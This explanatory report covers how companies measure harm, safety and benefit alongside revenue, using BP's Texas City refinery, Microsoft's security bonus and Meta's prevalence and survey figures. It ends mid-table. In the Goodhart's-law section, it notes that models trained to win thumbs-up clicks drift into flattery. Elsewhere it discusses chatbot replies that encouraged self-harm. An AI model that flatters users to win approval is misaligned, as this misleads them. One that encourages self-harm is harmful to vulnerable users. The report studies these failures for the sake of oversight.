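# Internal safety metrics reviewed alongside revenue: how AI companies measure harm and human benefit

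## What companies measure, and why harm and benefit are harder to count than revenue

Companies that sell AI products, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, know precisely how much money the products bring in and how many people use them. They know much less about how much harm or good the products do. Some companies have begun to show figures on harm, safety and human benefit to the same managers who review revenue, so that they can weigh these figures against revenue. The figures vary widely in quality, and a poor one can be worse than none because managers who see a reassuring number may stop looking for problems.

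### Six tests of a reliable figure

People trust a revenue figure largely because of the rules that govern it. In the United States, several of those rules date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Together, the rules suggest six tests that apply equally well to a measure of harm, safety or benefit and serve as the standard for the cases below.

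1. Definition. Does the figure have a fixed, written meaning? Accounting standards settle when a sale counts as revenue, so two accountants with the same books should reach nearly the same number.
2. Period. Does it appear on a regular schedule, whether the news is good or bad? Listed US companies report every quarter.
3. Owner. Does a named person answer for it? Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the chief executive and the chief finance officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact.
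4. Comparability. Can a reader set it beside earlier periods? Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in the Federal Register (2020) tells companies that change how they calculate a metric to consider disclosing the difference, the reason and the effect, and recasting the older figures to match.
5. Audit. Does anyone outside the company check it? A rule of the SEC (2003) obliges companies to file an outside accounting firm's report on their financial controls with the annual report. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, give the reason for such checks: a company's incentives in reporting on itself conflict with the market's need for transparency.
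6. Consequence. Does anything happen when the figure is bad? Criminal law deals only with false figures. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) sets a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report, and up to $5 million and twenty years for doing so wilfully. Missing a revenue target is no crime, but share prices fall, bonuses shrink and plans change. For a harm measure, the consequence that matters most is a changed decision, such as a delayed launch.

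User numbers do not pass all six. The SEC's guidance lists daily and monthly active users among the metrics it covers. Companies should define these metrics clearly and explain how management uses them, but the guidance does not call for an outside audit. The same list includes the number of data breaches and the number of account holders affected, which are effectively measures of harm. According to the guidance, the variables management uses to run the business may also be material to investors, in which case companies must disclose them. A company that does not use any harm measure to run its business has none to disclose on that basis.

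### The basic terms

The vocabulary for measuring harm comes from several trades, among them industrial safety, epidemiology and web experimentation. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measure | A count or rate of damage done to people | Twelve users in every million need medical treatment after following wrong advice on a dose. |
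| Safety measure | A figure on how well the safeguards against harm are working | The chatbot refuses 98% of requests for help in building a weapon. |
| Benefit measure | A figure on how much better off people are because of a product, as distinct from how much they use it | Students randomly given the chatbot for practice score higher in a later exam, without it, than students who practised from a textbook. |
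| Lagging indicator | A measure that counts harm after it has occurred | The company counts the injuries that users reported last quarter. |
| Leading indicator | A measure that moves before harm occurs | The number of overdue safety checks climbs in the month before a launch. |
| Proxy | A stand-in for a quantity that nobody can measure directly | The company counts thumbs-up clicks because it cannot find out whether the advice worked. |
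| Prevalence | The share of users, messages or views in a period that show a given problem | In one week, 3 in every 10,000 conversations contain dangerous medical advice. |
| Exposure | The amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, which turns a count into a rate | Fifty injuries are a far worse record after a million medical conversations than after a billion. |
| A/B test | An experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares the results | For two weeks half of a random sample of users gets a warmer tone, and the company compares how often each half returns. |
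| Guardrail metric | A measure that must not worsen beyond a set limit if a change is to launch, however much other measures improve | The warmer tone cannot launch if dangerous medical answers rise by more than 1%. |

A high refusal rate does not establish that few people came to harm. Safety engineers call a condition that could lead to injury a hazard, and use "harm" only for what someone actually experiences. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 research papers on AI ethics and found that most of them scored the model or its output. It found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and apart from a few on energy and emissions, none came with a plan for long-term tracking. The review covers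 published computing research up to early 2024, so company dashboards may be better. A company that borrows a measure from this literature will usually have to set its own threshold and tracking schedule.

Unclear definitions also make harm hard to measure. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. A manager would need to know what the 11% is a percentage of, which users it applies to, and under which conditions, but such figures rarely come with that information.

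Guardrail metrics are the most direct way to let a harm or safety measure stop a change that would increase growth. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a rule under which a company launches a change only if at least one success metric improves by a statistically significant amount, the data show that any worsening in each guardrail metric stays within a margin fixed beforehand, and no metric shows a statistically significant decline. The second condition is needed because a small, noisy experiment would nearly always pass if the company checked only whether the test had detected a worsening.

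A *neutral launch*, in which a test finds no clear effect either way, may still cause a loss that the test was too noisy to detect. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that companies calculate the expected loss on each metric, which grows with the noise in the experiment, and that a central board decide how large an expected loss should block a launch. The board could judge by the single worst metric or by a weighted sum of all the metrics. The weighted sum is more flexible, but someone has to specify how much extra use makes up for a given amount of extra harm.

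### Goodhart's law and time spent

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A proxy is useful because it has tracked the thing that matters. Once people work to raise the proxy, they also find ways to raise it that don't improve the thing that matters or even make it worse. Thumbs-up clicks may track good advice reasonably well until engineers train a model to win them. After that, flattery is an easy way to get more. OpenAI had a version of this problem with the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

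Time spent and return visits are weak proxies for benefit, even when no one has made them targets. A user who gets the right answer in one minute and leaves has done better than one who spends forty minutes getting it, though people do often return to what helps them. Schwartz and Waters note that a "correct" output may still need a good deal of checking and rework, which a usage log records as engagement. Williams and Scurrell propose session length, slowness to disengage and frequency of return as measures of a user's weakened ability to stop, a particular concern with adolescents, but they have not tested these measures against outcomes. Rising usage is consistent with both a product people value and one they cannot stop using, and more usage data of the same kind will not distinguish the two. To do that, a company has to measure something outside the product, such as whether the user's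 problem went away.

### Rare, delayed and diffuse harm

Some harms are hard to count because they are rare. If testers run 10,000 conversations and find no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence, by the "rule of three" approximation). At 100 million conversations a week, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous replies. Small counts also fluctuate. If a product causes four serious injuries in an average quarter, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one quarter in twenty, so a doubling may not mean the product has become more dangerous. Measuring rare harm therefore requires either a lot of exposure, such as the many millions of miles behind Waymo's crash rates, or a leading indicator that occurs more often than the harm itself.

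Some harm appears long after the decision that caused it. Schwartz and Waters give the example of psychological over-reliance on AI, which builds up over thousands of everyday interactions. A two-week A/B test ends too early to detect it, yet the company launches based on the result. By the time the effect appears, several newer versions may have replaced the one responsible. Williams and Scurrell argue that fixed checks of content before release cannot detect such harm even in principle, because it accumulates over months of use. They call one of their own examples, learners never properly acquiring skills, a hypothesis that still needs measuring. Measuring delayed harm requires following the same people over time, which is slow and expensive.

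Diffuse harm consists of effects on many people that are each too small for anyone to report. If a chatbot's plausible errors waste two minutes a week for each of ten million users, the total is more than 330,000 hours a week. A/B tests work best on this kind of harm because an average over millions of users can reveal a very small shift, provided that someone has chosen to measure the right quantity. A harm can also be both delayed and diffuse, as dependence on a chatbot probably is.

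Attribution complicates all of these. A company can count revenue from its invoices, but to measure harm or benefit it has to estimate what would have happened without the product. If a person in distress confides in a chatbot and later dies, they might have called a crisis line had there been no chatbot, or spoken to nobody, or died anyway. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a full analysis must consider net harm, which is the harm that involves AI minus the harm that AI prevented by displacing other causes. Random assignment is the standard way to find out what difference a product makes, but an ordinary A/B test compares two versions of a product and does not show what would happen without it.

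### Why public incident counts are no substitute

Outsiders can count harm from news reports instead of relying on the companies, but the total depends on what each source counts as an incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers news automatically in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

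Incident counts are also hard to compare over time, because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of the editors, reported 148 new entries for May to July 2026, including a 2021 arrest in Maryland. The new entries also included a cluster from Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search the local press there. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

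Even a stable count would be hard to interpret. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, it mixes three quantities, roughly as follows:

incidents recorded = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports

A 55% rise in recorded incidents in a year, such as from 233 to 362, could come from AI products becoming more dangerous, more widely used, or more written about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's high count could have any of the same three causes.

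Reported incidents are a small and unrepresentative share of the total. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that not all of their stories reach the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, found that the method favours acute, legally visible and alarming events, while dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI raises counts, whereas growing familiarity may lower them by making individual incidents less newsworthy. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

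Mengesha and colleagues show how far recorded incidents can fall below estimates of one kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations each year between US users and chatbots included a reply that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when the user had come for support. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. From usage data and figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, the researchers estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad replies fell from roughly 60% to 33% while the number of bad replies grew. These estimates are rough. The researchers' model gave a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both were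 rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

The weakest step was to apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, for lack of comparable numbers from other companies. Google, for one, had released none for Gemini by May 2026. One of the database's twelve entries for 2025 was a report of OpenAI's statement about its users, so in this instance the public record depended on a company's internal measurement.

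Reporting laws do not close the gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities have no duty to publish the reports. California's law applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's limits without approval. The EU act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but it does not specify how to analyse the data, so companies largely choose how to measure harm.

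## BP and Microsoft: safety measures in executive pay

A company can give a safety figure consequences by tying managers' pay to it. BP did this at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, where bonuses depended partly on the worker injury rate. In March 2005, while the injury rate was falling, an explosion there killed 15 people. Since 2024, Microsoft's directors have instead judged how well senior executives handle cybersecurity, and that judgement raises or lowers part of their cash bonuses.

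### The injury rate at Texas City

BP's managers watched two related harm measures, the lost-time incident rate and the personal-injury rate. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, said BP was "fixed on" them as measures of risk, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The first counts injuries that keep someone off work, and the second also takes in milder ones. US companies usually calculate such rates per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

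injury rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate has a written definition, comes out on schedule, and adjusts for exposure. But most of the injuries it counts come from everyday accidents, which Merritt described in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. The usual formula also gives every recorded injury the same weight, so a death adds no more to the rate than a broken wrist.

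According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), injury measures dominated the plant's goals, its managers' performance contracts and its bonus scheme. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but BP still raised the site's bonuses. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". He also credited their safety efforts with persuading a BP vice-president to raise the bonus scores.

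BP's refining executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City, but one of them told investigators that they held back because injury rates had improved.

### What the injury rate missed

The accident began during the restart of a unit that raises the octane of petrol. Operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud caught fire close to occupied trailers.

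Engineers classify this kind of accident under process safety, which Rodriguez (2011) defines as the safety of chemical processing itself, as distinct from how safely individual workers behave. A site can get better at preventing falls, which takes handrails and sensible footwear, while getting worse at preventing explosions, which takes working gauges, tested valves and procedures that match the equipment.

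BP had figures showing process safety problems at its Texas City refinery. Incidents in which a substance escaped from the refinery's pipes or vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The US Chemical Safety Board called this a measure that BP "tracked but not managed". By the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only a third of the repairs and other actions required after its own investigations of process safety incidents. It ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. In the first part of 2004 it lost $136 million to process accidents, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries.

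In late 2004 a consultancy, the Telos Group, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers said that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. The consultants heard that this was because injuries counted for or against managers "on their current watch", while the results of underspending on equipment might appear under a later manager. The refinery's business plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

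The Board and an independent panel reached the same view of BP's injury rate. BP had set up and paid for the panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, on the Board's urgent recommendation, according to *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. The panel accepted that BP had made workers safer from everyday injuries, but its central finding, quoted by Izundu in the trade press, was that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The two bodies disagreed about motive. According to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the Board blamed drastic cost-cutting. BP had asked its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% for 2005, and the head of the Texas City refinery won back less than half of that cut.

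After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, the British safety regulator had already warned BP that personal-injury figures were not a reliable guide to the risk of a major accident. The US regulator relied on much the same measure as BP. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, Oil & Gas Journal reported, and made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there over two decades.

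Counting explosions instead would not have solved the problem, because they are too rare. If a refinery has a disaster once every 30 years on average, about 97% of years will pass without one. If neglect doubles the risk, about 94% still will, so a bonus for a year without disaster would pay out almost as often at the neglected plant. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), the Baker panel's formal name, wrote in its opening statement that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and can lead to complacency.

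### The four tiers of API RP 754

The Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade body, to work with the United Steelworkers union on a standard for measuring process safety. The union left before the drafting committee finished, and API published the standard in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754). The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, from rare disasters down to routine tasks. The examples below for Tiers 1, 3 and 4 come from Texas City.

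| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps someone off work, an official evacuation, a fire costing at least $100,000, or the escape of a large quantity within an hour | The explosion of March 2005 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, such as a milder injury, a small fire or the escape of a smaller quantity | A leaking pump catches fire and operators put it out |
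| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems, such as running equipment outside its safe limits | Liquid in the tower rises above the range of its level gauge during a start-up |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems, such as whether staff finish safety tasks on time | The refinery completes 79% of its process safety actions by the due date, against a target of 90% |

Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which companies can publish as rates per 200,000 hours worked and use to compare themselves with one another. Tier 4 is mostly leading. Tier 3 is in between, since a Tier 3 event is a failure that has not yet hurt anyone. API intended Tiers 3 and 4 mainly for internal use, because each site has different equipment and sets its own limits.

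The lower tiers are useful because they produce enough events to learn from. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. A Tier 3 count would have flagged this repeatedly, but such a count depends on people and equipment to record the near misses. Operators did not report these episodes, managers did not look them up in the computer records, and the refinery's program for catching departures from safe limits was not fully working.

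Tier 4 has its own weakness, because staff can record a task as complete without doing it. The Board found that staff at Texas City had ticked off start-up steps that nobody had carried out and had marked an outdated procedure as current. Somebody had also ticked off the safety analysis for placing the trailers without any real study of the hazard.

AI companies could easily repeat BP's mistake. A falling rate of everyday errors in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence about rare failures, such as giving real help to someone building a weapon. A rough equivalent of Tier 3 would be the number of times a dangerous request got past one safeguard before a second one stopped it. For Tier 4, a company might track the share of serious flaws found in testing that engineers fixed by the agreed date.

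### Microsoft's security bonus

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. In April 2024 a federal panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The following month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on its security plans. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would make up a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus.

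Microsoft set out the resulting scheme in its October 2025 proxy statement, the document a listed US company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. It covers fiscal year 2025, which ended that June. Financial results determined 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus by formula. The other 30% rested on the directors' judgement in three equal categories, one of them security, each with a maximum score of 200%. Nadella's target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million, so the payout breaks down like this:

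| Part of Nadella's bonus, fiscal 2025 | Weight | Score | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Whole bonus | 100% | 127.4% | $9.56 million |

Security was Nadella's lowest score of the three, though still well above target. A score of zero would have cost him $1.05 million and left the whole bonus at 113% of target. By Windows Central's count, his total pay for the year was $96.5 million, about $84 million of it in stock awards, so the security payout was roughly 1% of the total. The stock awards depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business, with an adjustment for how Microsoft's shares performed against the wider market. Growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service,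 and related cloud products had a weight of 35%. If a security fix had slowed Azure's growth, far more of Nadella's pay would have depended on that growth than on the fix.

For the other top executives, half the cash bonus was based on judgement. If security counted for a third of that half, the share Smith described to Congress, it would make up about 17% of their bonuses. Half of their target stock awards also depended on the growth measures.

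The independent directors set Nadella's score on the advice of the board's compensation committee, and also considered the views of Microsoft's senior executives and his own assessment of his performance. The committee scored the others. The published reasons for Nadella's 140% are mostly about effort. Microsoft put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, helped more than 700 rural hospitals with cybersecurity, and opened a programme to share intelligence with European governments. It also claimed "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the initiative, but its explanation of the score gave no figures for that progress. Microsoft did not report the number of breaches, the number of customers affected or the time taken to close known holes in that explanation.

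In the same filing, Microsoft gave the revenue target for bonuses ($290.6 billion), the levels for the minimum and maximum payout, and the result ($289.2 billion). Revenue fell half a percent short, which reduced the payout for that part of the bonus to 96% of target. Shareholders can check every step of this calculation, whereas for security they can read the directors' reasons but have to trust their judgment.

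There is less evidence for 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reported that Nadella's pay fell about 6% to $90.6 million, and that weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business, had reduced his cash bonus. The article describes the October 2026 proxy statement but gives no security score, so it does not show whether the category still applies.

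### Attention, under-reporting and easy targets

The argument for tying pay to safety is that busy managers attend to what they are paid for. There is some direct evidence for this from BP's Texas City refinery, where the bonus formula included the share of process safety actions that staff finished on time until BP dropped that measure in 2003. The share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. This is one site, and the same years brought budget pressure and repeated reorganisation, so pay may explain only part of the drop. Still, the record on everyday injuries, which stayed in the formula, kept improving, so the bonus may have directed attention to the smaller danger.

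Microsoft's experience is harder to interpret. The company launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, months before it announced the change to pay, so it might have done much of the work anyway.

Critics of such bonuses argue that they teach people to hide bad news. Texas City had a reporting problem, but the Board did not show that bonuses caused it. The site's 2005 business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system, three appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. The Board attributed the underreporting to fear of blame and to managers who failed to act on reports. Bonuses are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because staff failed to report the high liquid levels in the tower, which did not count towards anyone's bonus.

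There is little wider research on this point. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for studies of whether safety incentive schemes change how many injuries workers report. It found two, and neither detected a relationship. Experts it interviewed nevertheless thought that rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting. Their concern is reasonable because a worker who reports a sprained ankle may cost a whole team its bonus, but two studies are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

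Microsoft's scheme largely avoids that problem because no count of breaches feeds into the score, so an executive gains nothing automatically by leaving an incident out. The scheme is more open to the other common objection, that boards set easy targets. Without a published target, outsiders can't tell whether 140% was generous. Directors also rely partly on executives' own accounts of their work, which tend to focus on effort because it is easier to describe than an attack that didn't happen.

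For fiscal 2024, before the security category existed, Nadella asked Microsoft's board to cut his cash bonus because of the company's security failings, and the board roughly halved it, a reduction of more than $5 million. Under the 2025 formula, the difference between the best and worst possible security scores was worth $1.5 million. A large cut after a serious failure is hard to mistake for a reward for effort, but it comes after the damage and gives executives a strong reason to play a failure down unless someone independent establishes what happened.

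### Pay at AI developers

Microsoft builds AI models and also sells other companies' models, but its bonus category concerns cyberattacks. The listed indicators include reducing security risks and responding faster to threats. None covers harm done by an AI model's answers or actions, although the same proxy statement describes Microsoft's work on responsible AI.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the first place to look for a broader scheme because it is selling shares to the public, and US rules require a prospectus to describe executive pay. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats safety as a matter of legal duty and control. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members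 have no financial stake will elect most of the board. These terms could matter more than a bonus because directors can delay a product or replace a chief executive. But they do not set anyone's pay, so they do not show whether Anthropic's executives earn less when a safety measure worsens.

Privately held developers generally do not have to publish executive pay, so outsiders usually know even less about them. It is therefore not established that any company whose main business is frontier AI ties executive pay to a safety measure. Even if one did, founders with large stakes would find a bonus the size of Microsoft's small compared with the change in their wealth when the share price moves.

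## Facebook: the prevalence of harmful posts against what users reported

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until late 2021, has published figures on harmful posts since 2018, whereas Microsoft publishes no figures behind its executives' security scores. Machine-learning systems rank the posts each user sees, and a small change to the ranking can alter both how many harmful posts people see and how often they open the app. Meta's main measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are of posts that break its rules. In 2021 Instagram also asked users about their own experiences, and the resulting figures were far higher.

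### How Meta estimates prevalence

Meta publishes a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it found before any user reported them. For hate speech, this rate passed 97%. But Meta conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate leaves out harmful posts that Meta missed. If Meta found 97 posts, users reported three more and 900 went unnoticed, the rate would still be 97%. Prevalence does cover the missed posts. Meta called prevalence its most important metric and said it used the same figure to judge its own work.

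The method, which the company explains in Meta's *Prevalence*, has four steps.

1. Sample. Meta draws a sample of views, not of posts. A view happens when a post appears on someone's screen, so a post that a million people see is far more likely to enter the sample than one that nobody opens.
2. Label. Reviewers decide whether each sampled post breaks a rule. In 2022 Meta said that at least two people checked every sample and a third settled disagreements. Its current description says only that two people "may" do so.
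3. Divide. Meta works out the share of all views that showed a violation.
4. Publish. Meta gives the result as a range with 95% confidence. It published every quarter until 2026 and now does so twice a year, with separate figures for each quarter.

The formula is simple:

prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content ÷ estimated views of all content

The sampling is harder because most violations are rare. A simple random sample would need roughly 850,000 labelled views to establish that prevalence lies between 0.05% and 0.06%. For some kinds of violation, Meta therefore samples more heavily where it expects to find them, then corrects for the uneven sampling. For example, if a tenth of views occur in Groups, where 0.5% of them show a violation, and the rest occur in the main feed, where 0.01% do, the true prevalence is 0.059%. A sample split evenly between the two would contain 0.255%,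 so each view from Groups must count for less in the final figure. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta can give only an upper limit on prevalence.

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison is fair, but it also points to a weakness. An average for all of Instagram doesn't show what a 14-year-old sees, just as a city's average pollution doesn't show what people beside a busy road breathe. Meta also assumes that harm is proportional to views, so a threat seen by the person it targets adds no more to the bullying figure than a mild insult seen by a stranger. Similarly, a death added no more to BP's injury rate than a broken wrist did.

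### Recent figures and the 2022 audit

The 2021 figures below come from Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), and the later ones come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Share of views showing a violation | Oct–Dec 2021 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.03% | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
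| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.03–0.04% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.01–0.02% | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

On these figures, the prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook has risen roughly sixfold since 2021, but part of the rise may come from changes in measurement. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta attributed the early 2025 increase to more sharing of such posts and to its efforts to reduce mistaken removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributed that quarter's increase mainly to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta attributed the 2026 increase mainly to "real world events". If better-trained reviewers recognise more violations, the older figures were too low, and users may have seen no more violence than before.

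Meta's 2022 report says that the effects of such changes appear in the period when the company makes them. Unless Meta also recasts the older figures, as the SEC's guidance suggests, a reader comparing two years may be comparing figures based on different standards.

Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the H1 reports, it credited the fall in nudity on Facebook to large language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. If similar models are used for both enforcement and measurement, a post that a model fails to recognise could escape both removal and the count, and prevalence would look lower than it is. Human checks on the labels reduce this risk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language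 model labels a fresh sample every day and its developers test it against a "gold set" of items with trusted labels. Such a system makes daily figures affordable, which helps a team see the effect of a change it made the week before.

Meta can also lower prevalence by removing too much. Since 2025 it has published its precision, the share of its enforcement decisions that were correct. At the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

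In 2022 Meta published an outside audit of its figures by the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY). EY examined the calculations for the last quarter of 2021 and the internal controls behind them, and concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly in all material respects. Sarang, a Meta manager, wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that the audit used the same framework for controls as the company's financial reporting. Few harm measures have been checked this formally. But EY expressly gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how reviewers had labelled the posts. It could therefore confirm that Meta's arithmetic was correct without checking whether the right posts had been counted as harmful, and several of the later jumps in the figures came from labelling.

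### The "bad for the world" experiments

Many posts that trouble people don't break Facebook's rules. In 2020 Facebook tested a way to show fewer of these posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the results, drawing on an internal summary.

Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached a large audience, which alarmed some employees. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and placed those posts lower in people's feeds. The project's name, "P(Bad for the World)", refers to the probability that the model predicted.

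In early tests, users saw fewer objectionable posts, as intended, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each opening a session, and its executives watch the number of sessions closely. According to the summary, the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team ran a second experiment that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this weaker version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the earlier one but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

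Facebook used sessions, a growth figure, as the guardrail metric, and the team reduced harm only as far as that limit allowed. The measure of harm still had some effect, since the approved version demoted posts that users disliked. Whether the compromise was reasonable depends on the size of the effects on bad posts and on sessions, which Roose and his co-authors did not report. Giving up a large reduction in bad posts to avoid losing one session in a thousand would be hard to defend, but Facebook would have had a better case if the loss had been one session in ten, because people also open the app for things they value.

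The users' judgments were also a rough proxy for harm. Someone may call a post bad for the world because it accurately reports a massacre or supports a party they dislike.

A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but according to the internal summary, Facebook tried a different approach because sessions fell. Facebook accepted some risk to usage in an emergency. Days after the US election of November 2020, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to give more weight to the quality of news publishers, although nobody knew how this might affect time spent. Some employees wanted to keep the change. The executive in charge of the work, Guy Rosen, said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

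### The BEEF survey on Instagram

Arturo Béjar led the engineering teams that protected Facebook's users from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, partly because strangers had been sending his teenage daughter sexual messages on the app. During his two years there, Instagram ran a survey called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework.

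Meta (2024) wrote in an internal slide deck, later a court exhibit, that the survey was meant to track users' bad experiences every six months, including those that broke no rules. Instagram surveyed a random sample of users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. The sample included almost 240,000 people, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, an analysis by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH).

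Each person answered questions on five issues, chosen at random by the software from a list of 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Another asked whether anyone had insulted, threatened or excluded the user, damaged their reputation or contacted them inappropriately. People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened longer ago, or had not happened. Those who reported a recent problem then answered further questions about one such problem, including where on Instagram it had happened and how it had made them feel.

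The next table gives results for users aged 13 to 15. The initial figures come from *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. The later ones come from the hearing, as transcribed in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

| In the last seven days | Initial figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | 11% |
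| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 39.4% | About 20% |

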